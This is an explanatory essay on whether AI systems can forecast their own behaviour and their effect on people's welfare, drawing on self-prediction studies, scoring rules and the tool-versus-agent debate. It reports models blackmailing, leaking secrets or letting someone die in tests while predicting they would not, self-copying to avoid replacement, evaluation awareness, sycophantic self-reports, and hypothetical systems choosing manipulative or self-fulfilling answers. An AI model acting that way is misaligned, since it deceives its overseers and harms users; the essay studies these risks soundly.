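# Can an AI System Forecast Its Own Effect on Human Welfare, and Would the Forecast Show Whether It Is Dangerous?

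## What would an AI system have to predict to know its effect on people?

Companies that build AI systems try to find out before release whether a system will help or harm people. They test it and sometimes run trials with users. They can also gather evidence more cheaply by asking the system itself, since a chatbot will answer questions about what it will do and what will result. The value of its answers as evidence depends on what it would need to know to get them right.

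In October 2026, after the AI company Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, the Dubai newspaper Gulf News put a version of this question to the company's chatbot, Claude, asking whether Anthropic's AI could pose a catastrophic risk to humanity. "The short answer is yes, in principle," Claude replied, and added that the filing makes the same point. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, the company warned that advanced AI without enough safeguards and oversight could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Claude called this language "a disclosure, not a forecast". It also said that it could not fully verify its own inner workings, that readers shouldn't take its word for it, and that trust had to come from outside testing and oversight.

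That reply is sensible but almost useless as a forecast. It doesn't give a probability, a time period or a specific harm, and anyone who had read the filing could have written it. The developers of a real product would need a much more specific forecast.

Suppose a company has built an assistant that gives personal advice on health, money, work and relationships, and is about to release it to ten million people for a year. The developers ask the assistant whether these people will be better off, and how likely it is to do serious harm. "Better off" here means better off than the same people would have been that year without the assistant. The developers ask about serious harm separately because an average can hide it. For example, the assistant might leave most users slightly happier but put a few thousand in hospital.

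The assistant, like Claude, is a language model, a program trained on an enormous body of writing to produce text piece by piece. Its developers have fine-tuned it to behave like an adviser, which means they trained it further on a smaller set of examples or ratings. They may also put it inside a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and the ability to act, for instance by sending an email or booking an appointment. The model and the scaffold together are called an agent.

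### Four predictions inside one answer

To answer the developers truly, the assistant would have to get four things right:

1. What will it do? It has to predict its own advice, and its actions if it is an agent, across whatever ten million people bring to it.
2. How will people react? Some will follow the advice, some will ignore it or misread it, and some will come back every night.
3. Is the result good for them? This is a question about welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes for that person, and theories differ on what that consists in.
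4. Is the answer that reaches the developers honest and usable? A system could hold a good forecast and report a different one, or report it in terms too vague to act on.

Part of this division comes from *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026), which examines tests in which testers describe a situation to a language model and ask what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that reading the replies as predictions requires assuming that the model has reliable information about how it would act inside a scaffold (the knowledge assumption) and that it reliably passes that information on when asked (the transmission assumption). These assumptions match the questions about the assistant's conduct and its honesty. The questions about people's reactions and their welfare are needed because safety depends on outcomes as well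 as outputs, and the same advice can be harmless to one reader and ruinous to another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young note that outcomes matter but set the point aside.

The steps really do come apart. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran something like the advice assistant on a small scale for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They had 2,302 people in Britain talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o for twenty minutes, most of them about a problem with health, work or relationships, and a control group about hobbies. Very little of the advice was bad. Two to three weeks later about 75% of the people who had discussed a personal problem reported following the advice. Someone who knew only those two facts would probably guess that these people ended up better off than the control group, and would be wrong: the trial found no lasting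 difference in well-being. (Even this leaves the developers' question open, because the control group also talked to a chatbot. The trial can't tell how either group would have fared with no chatbot at all.)

Modest errors compound quickly over four steps. As a hypothetical example, if the assistant has an 80% chance of being right at each step, and the steps are independent, its chance of being right at all four is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. At 90% per step, it is about 66%. For the assistant to have an 80% chance of getting all four right, its chance at each step would have to be nearly 95%.

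The 41% figure assumes that the four errors are independent, which is doubtful. The chance of getting everything right could be anywhere from 20%, if the errors never overlapped, to 80%, if they always occurred together. There is good reason to expect some overlap, because an assistant that is wrong about what advice it will give is forecasting people's reactions to the wrong advice. A common bias could also affect several steps. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked language models how often they, and AI agents in general, would behave in various harmful ways. The models' estimates for themselves were about 15 percentage points lower on average. Nobody has shown that the same bias affects forecasts of users' reactions or welfare, but it would be rash to assume that it affects only the first step.

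When errors tend to be in the same direction, an AI system is more likely to get every estimate right, but its failures are also worse because the errors don't cancel each other out. Suppose an assistant with ten million users estimates that 0.2% of them will get seriously bad advice, that 40% of those will act on it, and that 10% of those who act will come to serious harm. Its forecast is that 800 people will be seriously harmed. If each of the three percentages is half the true one, the true number is 6,400.

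### Past conduct, future conduct and effects

What a system "knows about itself" can refer to three abilities that require different information, though discussions tend to conflate them. The first is reporting past behaviour. An AI assistant with access to its logs can count how often it told testers last week to see a doctor. The second is predicting its own behaviour, such as how often it will send users with chest pain to a doctor next year. The third is predicting its effect on people, such as whether fewer of those users will die, which requires information about the users, their doctors and what would have happened otherwise.

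A self-report is any statement a system makes about its own conduct, dispositions or aims, including its past conduct. A self-prediction is a self-report that states in advance what the system will do in a described situation. An effect forecast predicts how the system's use will change people's welfare, and self-prediction is only one part of it. An assistant that counts its past referrals perfectly has not shown that it can predict its own behaviour or its effect on people's welfare. Its record may also become outdated, since developers often fine-tune a system again before release, and Blandfort and Pawar found that even training a model on its own record changes the behaviour it is supposed to predict.

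Researchers usually test self-prediction by correlating a model's predicted rates across many situations with the measured rates. A correlation of 1 means the two sets rise and fall together exactly, and a correlation near 0 means neither helps predict the other. Blandfort and Pawar found a correlation of 0.04 when they gave the models only a description of the situation. Even a high correlation would not be enough for developers, because correlation rewards ranking the situations correctly. A model that predicts every harmful rate at a tenth of its true value can have a perfect correlation and still badly underestimate the danger.

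Self-reports also change with the wording of the request. In September 2026, the magazine Nautilus described an exchange in which a user asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, whether AIs were going to kill everyone. Grok answered "No", but when the user told it to play devil's advocate and be harsh, it wrote that AIs would wipe humans out deliberately. The user had asked for a harsh answer, so it shouldn't be treated as a real plan. But the reassuring answer was also a response to a prompt, and the exchange gives no reason to treat it as a better forecast.

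### What "dangerous" means

A system is dangerous if it has a non-negligible chance of causing serious harm across the conditions in which people will use it, including rare ones. What counts as negligible is a judgement, and it should depend on how bad the harm would be, since most people would tolerate a higher chance of one serious injury than of a thousand deaths.

Danger in this sense is a disposition, like the fragility of a glass that nobody has dropped. So a year without harm doesn't prove that a system isn't dangerous. Suppose developers think their assistant is equally likely to be harmless or to have a 2% chance per year of causing a disaster. After a year without one, they should lower the probability that it is dangerous only from 50% to about 49.5%, because such a year was very likely either way.

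Scale makes this worse, because a model may give safe responses throughout a small beta test and still produce dangerous ones when it handles billions of requests (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). If a failure occurs once in a million conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of including it. If ten million people then hold a hundred conversations each, it will happen about a thousand times. A small share of participants in a trial can also become a large number of people after release. In the British trial, the researchers filtered out potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them. Luettgau and colleagues calculate that without the filter, 22 participants (0.96%) would have seen at least one. The same share of ten million people is 96,000, after a single conversation each. Twenty-two cases from one country are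 weak evidence for that figure, but it gives the order of magnitude that developers have to worry about.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that nobody can assume an advanced AI system will behave in new situations much as it did in tests. A handful of trials can show that a car is safe because it will behave much the same way on other roads. They add that a few strong deviations can overturn a judgment that a system is safe. Being tested may also change how a system behaves. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, Anthropic conceded in a draft of its share prospectus that models' possible awareness of being evaluated significantly limits its ability to assess their safety. An assistant asked to forecast its own effect faces the same difficulty, because it has to imagine the rare situations in which it would go wrong, and a handful of imagined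 cases will probably miss them.

### How to score a forecast

If the assistant does give a probability, the developers need a way to judge how good it is. One standard is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster says 20%, the event happens about one time in five. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, gives a real example of poor calibration from a set of 85 rain forecasts. When the forecasters had put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained only half the time.

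Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, and his complaint was that many scoring systems tempted forecasters to "hedge" or play the system, forecasting something other than what they believed. His remedy was to score each forecast by the square of its distance from what happened, counting the event as 1 if it occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. (He added up the squares for rain and for no rain, which doubles every number below and changes nothing else.)

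Suppose the assistant assigns a 20% probability to complaints to a regulator passing some threshold during the year. The table shows its expected penalty for three possible answers.

| Stated chance | Penalty if it happens | Penalty if it doesn't | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A forecaster minimizes the expected penalty by stating the probability they believe. If they believe the chance is q and state p, the expected penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). They can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q. Brier wrote that a forecaster who states only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself".

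Statisticians call a rule of this kind proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as proper if stating the probabilities one actually believes gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other forecast does as well. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) stresses that this guarantee holds only if the forecast does not influence the event. The guarantee also assumes that the forecaster is trying to get a good score.

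Even with both conditions in place, the developers can't judge calibration from one release, because it gives only one outcome. They could instead ask for thousands of smaller forecasts, such as whether a particular tester will follow a particular piece of advice within a month, and check those. That would be worth doing, but it would mostly measure skill at forecasting common events. For rare events, Brier's rule gives little incentive to distinguish a small chance from none. If the true chance of a disaster is one in a thousand and the assistant states zero, the error adds only 0.001 squared, or one millionth, to its expected penalty. The logarithmic rule, which is also strictly proper, gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who states zero for something that then happens. But the penalty applies only if the disaster happens, which here means about once in a thousand releases.

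## Can a model predict its own behaviour?

The advice assistant's developers first need a forecast of what the assistant will do. They can get much of this forecast by running the assistant on thousands of test conversations and counting how often each behaviour occurs. Asking the assistant to predict its own behaviour is worthwhile only if its answer adds information that the counts don't provide, for instance about situations that nobody has tested.

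Intuitively, a model should be able to predict its own behaviour, since people know things about themselves that onlookers have to infer. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a paper on whether language models can control their internal states, gives the example of hunger. You know whether you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, while other people have to rely on your face, your words or a physiological measurement. Philosophers call this privileged access. An AI system would have it if it held information about itself that an outside observer with the same records lacked. A language model might get such information from its activations, the many internal numbers it computes between reading a prompt and producing a word, which never appear in the transcript.

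But a model's true statement about itself can also be a good guess. *In-Context Neurofeedback* reports Comsa and Shanahan's finding that a model could correctly identify its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is, after writing a sentence. However, when asked to write a "factual" sentence, the model generally reports a low temperature. It therefore seems to be judging by the kind of sentence, which anyone could do, rather than by introspection. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, adds that Song and colleagues found models no better at predicting their own temperature than at predicting other models'. Any test of whether a model has privileged access to its own states therefore needs to compare its predictions with those of a second predictor.

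### The case for privileged access

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Looking Inward*. They fine-tuned a model on about 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, each asking for some property of the reply it would give to a prompt, such as the reply's second character or whether a number in it would be even. They then fine-tuned a different model on the same examples. If the examples contained everything the first model knows about itself, the second model should predict the first model's behaviour equally well. But the first model was more accurate by about 17 percentage points. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting itself from 32.6% to 49.4%.

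This was the best evidence for privileged access when it appeared, and the design is still clever, but it leaves a lot open. Even after training, GPT-4o was wrong about half the time on questions about small features of short replies, and the method failed on longer outputs and on related tasks outside the training. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises the further problem that two models trained on different data may differ in ways that have nothing to do with introspection. The second model starts with its own habits and has to learn from examples the habits the first already has.

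It is also unclear what the winning model is doing. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, one of the paper's authors suggested "self-simulation" as a possible mechanism, in which the model in effect works out its reply to the prompt and bases its answer on that reply. The same author added that it is easy to run experiments in which models show no advantage in predicting themselves. Self-simulation would be a real ability, but developers would have little use for it, because they can send the assistant a particular message and see how it replies.

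The more recent *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to understanding. The researchers searched real conversations for odd behaviour, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma model misdescribed a short function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. The training worked, even on conversations from a source the models hadn't seen. But the researchers don't claim that the models did this through introspection or privileged access. The models may have learned general patterns, such as that misleading names lead to mistakes, which an outside observer could learn too.

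### Predicted rates against measured rates

In 2026, Blandfort and Pawar ran a much broader test, covering general tendencies instead of single replies. Five of their nine evaluations use questions to measure demographic bias, factual knowledge, sycophancy, gaming a points system, and lying under pressure. The other four test whether the model, acting as an agent, misuses a forbidden tool, breaks an airline's booking rules, passes a customer on to a human, or resorts to acts such as blackmail when its goals are threatened. They tested twelve model entries from six labs. Six of the twelve entries were small or mid-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without step-by-step reasoning.

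In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, a model answers twenty multiple-choice questions in each of 57 exam subjects. The user then insists on a different option, and the researchers record how many of its correct answers the model gives up. In a made-up example, a model that got 15 law questions right and gave up 6 of those answers would have a rate of 40% for law. Separately, the researchers describe the situation and ask the model in how many cases out of 100 it would change its answer. If the model can predict its own behaviour, its estimates should be higher for the subjects in which its measured rate is higher.

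Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, answered 0% for every subject. Because its answers never varied, their correlation with the measured rates is undefined, and Blandfort and Pawar score such cases as zero. Llama did better when it saw the actual questions and the user's pushback and predicted its response to each, reaching a correlation of 0.20. The average rate at which other models caved, calculated without asking Llama anything, reached a correlation of 0.37.

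Across all nine evaluations, the averages were as follows.

| What the predictor has | Whose behaviour the question is about | Correlation with the model's measured rates |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | The model itself | 0.04 |
| A description of the situation | AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's measured record in other situations | The model itself | 0.19 |
| The same record, read by another model | The model under test | 0.28 |
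| The exact test items | The model itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test items | AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test items, with other models answering | Each of those models itself (answers averaged) | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured rates | Nobody is asked | 0.53 |

The controls suggest that the rise from 0.04 to 0.24 came from the extra information. Without them, it would look like modest self-knowledge that emerges when the question is specific enough. Replacing "you" with "capable AI agents in general" did not make the predictions worse, and the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error. Claude Sonnet 4, used as a fixed outside analyst, made better use of a model's record than the model itself did.

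Two of the figures are weaker evidence against self-prediction than they seem. The 0.35 comes from averaging many models' answers, which tends to cancel out individual errors. That gives the average an advantage over a single model's answers, regardless of how well models know themselves. A better comparison pairs each model's answers with the behaviour of one model at a time. In that comparison, answers matched the answering model's own behaviour at 0.27 and other models' behaviour at 0.25. The 0.53 isn't a fair comparison either, because it requires running the other models on the same test. Blandfort and Pawar use it to estimate how much of the behaviour models share, and say that self-prediction doesn't need to beat it.

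That estimate matters because a model can't show self-knowledge where all models behave alike. Only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation in factual knowledge was specific to the model, compared with about 97% on one of the airline measures. Self-predictions captured little of this model-specific variation, even on tests where there was a lot of it. Self-predictions from the exact items still had a correlation of 0.12 with the variation that other models' behaviour couldn't predict. This could reflect a little self-knowledge, or just that the model read the items well.

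The researchers tried several ways of drawing out information that the models might be withholding. One was a survey technique in which the model reports only how many behaviours on a list it would engage in, without identifying which ones, but this revealed nothing. Asking in slang, with a remark that models do this all the time, produced a correlation of about 0.47 for one model on one evaluation, and flat denial or noise from the others. The researchers concede that these attempts can't rule out a model that hides its tendencies on purpose. The attempts do make it unlikely that the poor results come from how the questions were worded.

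### What the word "you" does to the answer

Models consistently gave more flattering answers when asked about "you" than about AI agents in general. The gap between the two estimates was 15 points, and it shrank to about 9 when the models saw the exact test items. The direction of the gap depended on which answer was more flattering. On factual knowledge, where a high score looks good, naming the model raised its estimate.

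One possible reason is that models seem to treat "how often would you do this?" as a question about policy ("I would not"), but treat the same question about AI agents in general as one about frequency. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, 72% of the answers about "you" were exactly zero. The share fell to 49% when Blandfort and Pawar changed only the subject of the question to AI agents in general.

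More detail in the prompt can make these predictions less accurate. In the points-gaming test, Google's Gemini model at first predicted an average rate of 75%, but it predicted zero when given a prompt that explicitly described the behaviour as choosing a wrong answer for points. Models also almost always predicted 0% when given the full text of scenarios that give them an incentive to blackmail, leak secrets or let somebody die. In the lethal scenario, some measured rates were as high as 85%.

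The advice assistant's developers would therefore do better to ask what a capable AI assistant would do than what *this* assistant would do. With the exact items, the general question understated the measured rates by 2 points on average, compared with 9 for the question about this assistant, and ranked the situations at least as well. However, neither question provides a forecast specific to their own assistant.

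### One reply or a general tendency

Other studies from 2026 had more encouraging results. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks such as naming one of the first ten words of a reply before writing it, or predicting which side of an ethical dilemma they would take after reasoning at length. The models had to predict without writing out any reasoning first. They predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. On the dilemmas, GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its choices after long reasoning than its snap judgements were. This success is relevant to advice assistants because people bring them fairly similar problems.

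But the rival models in that study had no record of the target's behaviour to learn from, which makes them a weaker comparison than those in Looking Inward. A model can also have a self-advantage without self-knowledge. In an exploratory analysis, Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict how a different model, identified by name, would score on factual questions. The predictions matched the predictor's own scores (0.28) better than the named model's (0.21). Apparently, reading a question triggers the model's own way of answering it, and this influences its predictions about any model but makes them more accurate when it is predicting itself.

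Models seem to succeed even more clearly at predicting their own refusals. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four models whether they would refuse 300 requests, each worded three ways, ranging from safe questions to clearly harmful ones. He then made the requests in fresh conversations to check the predictions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 95.7% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 93.0%, GPT-5.2 88.9% and Llama 3.1 405B 80.0%.

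The study gives no baseline for these figures, because it doesn't test whether another model could have predicted the refusals equally well. Its data do allow a rough estimate. Models refused 0.3% of the "borderline" requests and 57% of the "likely harmful" ones. If they answered all the milder requests and refused all the clearly harmful ones, a rule based only on the harm label, predicting refusal for the top two of the five levels, would be right about 93% of the time. That is as good as Claude Sonnet 4 and better than two of the other models, even though the rule uses no information about any particular model.

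Accuracy was much lower, between 55.6% and 77.8%, on requests that a model usually but not always answered, which is where a forecast would be most useful. Stated confidence was a useful guide to accuracy for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was right 98.3% of the time when it gave the highest confidence rating, as it did for 85% of requests. GPT-5.2 gave the highest rating to 80% of the forecasts it got wrong. Gondil suggests sending low-confidence cases to a human, which seems reasonable for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but risky for GPT-5.2.

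*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) provides the evidence that models have actual access to their internal states. Lindsey recorded the activations associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, added them to a model's activations during an unrelated task, and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. Under the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, before they had written anything that could have revealed it. So a model's statements about itself can depend on its internal states. But Lindsey calls the capacity "highly unreliable", and noticing a current state is a different skill from forecasting one's behaviour over a year.

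Predicting a single reply and knowing a general tendency may be separate abilities, which would explain most of these results. Blandfort and Pawar tested this directly by repeating the Looking Inward training on four open models. Llama 3.3's accuracy at predicting features of its next reply rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its stated and measured tendencies barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. The other three models showed a similar pattern. With the first ability, the assistant could tell developers how it will respond to one particular message about chest pain, and with the second, what share of such messages it will answer by sending people to a doctor.

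In principle, developers could forecast a model's average behaviour by predicting thousands of single replies and averaging the predictions. The exact-items condition used roughly this method, with up to twenty items per situation, and the result was 0.24. The method also requires having the messages in advance, and developers who have them can run the assistant on them instead.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest a reason why training helps a model predict the features of a reply but not a rate across many situations. The activations that produce a reply may already contain its features, so training only has to connect them to the answer, whereas no single run of the model contains the rate. They present this as a hypothesis, and nobody has yet looked inside a model to check it.

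Training a model directly on its own rates also changes the model. The same researchers measured how much more often four models endorsed a behaviour when "yes" was the endorsing answer than when "no" was, and trained each model on its own results. All four got better at predicting this gap in new categories, but the gap itself moved, by about 5 percentage points for Gemma and 27 for Llama. Qwen's new predictions correlated at 0.95 with its old behaviour and 0.85 with its new behaviour, so it was partly describing its behaviour before training. Llama's predictions, however, fitted its new behaviour better (0.93 against 0.74). Anyone who trains a model this way has to measure its behaviour again afterwards. The improvement in prediction also didn't carry over reliably to the nine evaluations.

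There is also little sign that larger models are better at predicting their own behaviour. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, correlations for the leading models' self-reports were only 0.02 higher than for those of the smaller models. The uncertainty range is −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement is possible. Lindsey found that the most capable models were best at noticing planted concepts, and general self-prediction may also improve in future models.

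### When the model becomes an agent

Self-prediction gets harder if the developers give the assistant tools to send emails and book appointments. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that the answers a model without tools gives about described scenarios don't show how an agent built on the same model would behave. In the questionnaire version of their example, a model at an AI company reads that the company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and is asked whether it will. In the agent version, it receives a feed of lunch plans, gossip about a rival's product, a fire safety policy, and a cheerful email announcing an update. Nobody points out that the email concerns the agent itself, or that it could copy itself.

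A questionnaire also usually offers a few ready-made answers, whereas an agent acts through many small steps, each of which may look harmless. The agent adapts to the results of its actions, and errors in its earlier output make further errors more likely. The scaffold also changes the model's processing by adding memory and prompting it to plan.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young themselves call the evidence that these differences matter preliminary. Much of what they cite shows that scaffolds change what models *can* do. In one experiment, a simple scaffold raised success at a number puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. This makes changes in conduct plausible, but a model that knew about its scaffold could allow for them. Other studies measure conduct directly. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models which usually refuse harmful requests in chat often carry them out as agents, even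 when no one tries to trick them. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that standard safety training fixed a misaligned model's behaviour in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. But these studies compare conduct in different settings, rather than a model's forecast with what the agent did.

Strangers to Themselves provides that missing comparison in its agentic evaluations, and the results mostly support the argument. With the exact test items, self-prediction had an average correlation of 0.31 on the five question-answering evaluations and 0.14 on the four agentic ones. Part of the gap may arise because the model saw only the opening of each long interaction, which makes the rest hard to forecast, but an assistant would face the same difficulty before release.

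The best reply is that models keep acquiring abilities nobody trained them for. Some can already describe habits they picked up in fine-tuning, such as writing insecure code, without having been trained to describe them. Next year's models might also be able to forecast how they will act as agents. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept the examples and call the question open, but doubt that this ability will arise by itself. The model would have to imagine the situation, have an accurate picture of itself, and combine the two. A short description fits countless real situations, so the model would also have to predict its behaviour across all of them, including the rare ones where the worst harm occurs. This seems to me an accurate description of the difficulty.

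 It doesn't prove that future models will fail.

Developers could also narrow the gap by asking the assistant the question inside its scaffold, with a realistic inbox. That would address the differences in input and processing, but not how a long interaction unfolds. It would also mean building most of a realistic test, so they might as well let the agent act and observe it, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young recommend. They allow that questionnaires may be useful for narrow risks in chat, so their argument applies less strongly to an assistant that only talks.

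Observed behaviour can also be a poor predictor. Blandfort and Pawar also had a model write new scenarios from each description and measured behaviour in those. The results predicted behaviour in the original tests poorly, with an average correlation of 0.14. The blackmail and leaking scenarios were the exception, at 0.56. That correlation fell to 0.27 when the scenario writer was given the original prompts, because it copied the format of the email inbox without recreating the pressure that led models to misbehave.

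### How well do people do?

People are not very good at predicting their own behaviour. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"*, found that people overestimated how generous they would be but predicted other people's generosity more accurately. The language models' forecasts are also more realistic when they are about somebody else.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young collect further evidence from humans. FeldmanHall and colleagues found that people's answers to hypothetical moral problems differed more from their real choices when the description gave less context. Bostyn and colleagues found that people's answers to dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several, like the trolley problem, didn't predict what they did in a real-life version. Expertise in ethics doesn't seem to help much. Professional ethicists vote and answer students' emails about as often as their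 peers, and return library books no more reliably.

People and models may fail for different reasons. An adult can draw, however selectively, on decades of experience of their own behaviour. A language model's original training text can't include its own behaviour, because that text was written before the model existed. The text does include a great deal about AI assistants in general, which would explain why models describe themselves so generically. A company could partly make up for this by giving the assistant a searchable log of its past conversations. The assistant might then describe its habits accurately without any introspection. But an outside analyst could read the same log, and in the only direct comparison so far, the analyst made better predictions.

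## Can a system foresee how people will react to its answers?

Even if developers knew exactly what their assistant would tell people, they would still need to know what people would do with the advice. Writers on AI safety discussed a version of this problem about ten years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when they argued over whether a system that only gives answers would be safe.

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then co-ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a group working on the risks of superhuman AI. One of his complaints was that the group neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores several routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can take that route, ask for another or ignore it.

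Karnofsky described agents and tools as programs that work in two steps. Both first calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given a fixed body of data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool summarizes the calculation for the user, including the action's likely results. A tool might misread a question and rank the options badly. But because it isn't trying to get anything, Karnofsky saw "no reason to expect intentional trickery or manipulation" in how it displayed its results. People could examine its reasoning and predictions without worrying that it was misleading them on purpose. The assistant's developers want people to be able to do the same with the assistant.

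Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied that the problem is summarizing the plan for the user. A route is easy to display, but most plans aren't. If you ask a chess computer why you should move your pawn, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. If a system recommends a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, nobody can check the claim by looking at the sequence. The system therefore has to choose among many explanations, and a natural standard is whether the user ends up with true beliefs about the consequences. To apply that standard, the system has to model the user, predict what the user will believe after each explanation, and choose the explanation that scores best. Yudkowsky argued that this sounds much less safe than "showing someone a plan".

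### The patient's question

In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks a system for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system answers that he won't get rid of it and will inevitably die soon, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. The patient despairs and kills himself. His death gets rid of the disease at no cost and fulfils the prediction that he would die soon.

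This can happen without malice if the system searches through possible answers for one that scores well, because an answer that makes itself true scores very well. A milder example with made-up numbers shows how the choice of answer depends on the aim. Suppose an unpleasant treatment cures 60% of patients who finish it, nobody recovers without it, and patients believe whatever the system tells them. If they hear the truth, half finish the treatment, so 30% recover. The last column gives the expected penalty under Brier's rule for the patient's believed chance of recovery.

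| Answer | Patients who finish treatment | Patients who recover | Believed chance of recovery | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You won't recover." | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.00 |
| "Treatment cures 60% of those who finish it, and half finish." | 50% | 30% | 30% | 0.21 |
| "Treatment always works." | 100% | 60% | 100% | 0.40 |
| "You aren't ill." | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.00 |

A system might aim at accurate beliefs, the best outcome or the user's happiness, but none of these aims would lead it to give the honest answer. If it aims at accurate beliefs, it will say "You won't recover", because the patient then expects to stay ill and does. A ban on false predictions wouldn't stop it, because hearing the prediction makes it true. If it aims at the best outcome, it will falsely say that the treatment always works, because that doubles the number of recoveries. Yudkowsky similarly argued that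 a system that chooses answers only by their results might tell people something false because acting on it leads to a good outcome. If it aims at the user's happiness, it will say "You aren't ill" until the symptoms get worse, though a pleased user may not be better off. Yudkowsky's own example of this aim was a system that persuades people to take drugs.

An obvious fix is to combine the aims, for instance by choosing the answer with the best outcome among those that leave the patient with true beliefs about the treatment. That works here, but a treatment can be described truthfully in many ways. "It cures 60%" and "it fails 40%" may lead different numbers of people to finish it, so the system would still be choosing its words for their effect. Yudkowsky's point was that "just make suggestions" is an English phrase that somebody still has to turn into a program that works as intended. He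 didn't claim that any particular failure was certain.

### Predicting a reaction and steering it

A good reply on Karnofsky's side is that a program can work out its answer first and then present it by a fixed rule, as Google Maps does, without considering how the user will react. On this view, the system would search through users' reactions only if somebody built it to.

This reply depends on the difference between predicting a reaction and choosing an answer for the reaction it will produce. Suppose the assistant has a component that estimates how a person will respond to any message. The assistant might choose its advice about back pain for medical reasons, then tell the developers that about 30% of users will probably ignore it. Or it might run the component on a hundred drafts and send the one with the best predicted response. Improving the component would give the developers better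 information in the first case, but would give the assistant more influence over users in the second.

Steering also weakens the forecast as evidence. A forecast that users will be satisfied with some advice may come true because the assistant searched for advice that would satisfy them, even if the advice is bad. Developers are users too, and if the assistant chooses which forecast of its effects to give them by predicting their reactions, they will see the one it expected them to respond to best, which may not be the most accurate.

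Karnofsky's separation is harder to maintain in a language model than in Google Maps. Developers commonly fine-tune assistants on people's ratings, which favours replies that people react well to, even if the model never explicitly predicts a reaction. The code also has no separate summarizing step that developers could inspect or replace. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a later reply to Karnofsky, adds that a question-answering system's responses might manipulate users into asking easy and useless questions. For example, if developers scored an advice assistant on how well it predicted its users, its score would improve if those users became more predictable.

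How much this matters depends on how well models can predict people. A model that can't foresee people's reactions can't warn its developers about them, but it also can't deliberately exploit them very well.

### Average reactions

Language models are good at predicting how groups of people will respond on average. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested this in a 2024 working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. In a typical survey experiment, people read one of several texts and then answer questions, and the effect of a text is the difference it makes to the answers. The researchers had GPT-4 simulate how samples of Americans would answer after reading each version, then calculated the effects from those answers. Across 476 effects, the predictions had a correlation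 of 0.85 with the real results, at least as high as that of human forecasters. For unpublished studies, which GPT-4 couldn't have seen in training, the correlation was 0.90.

The version published in *Nature* in 2026, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, used a slightly different set of 469 effects. It again found strong correlations, but the predictions systematically overestimated the size of the effects. Correlations were lower in 15 "megastudies", very large trials that compare many interventions at once, though expert forecasters did no better there.

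A forecaster like this can help developers decide which of two warnings will work better, but not how many people the better one will protect, because it can greatly overestimate the size of an effect. In *Automated Social Science* (2024), a model predicted the results of experiments in which other instances of language models played the participants. Its estimates of the effects were on average 13.2 times too large. So a model that can simulate people may not be able to predict how those simulated people will behave.

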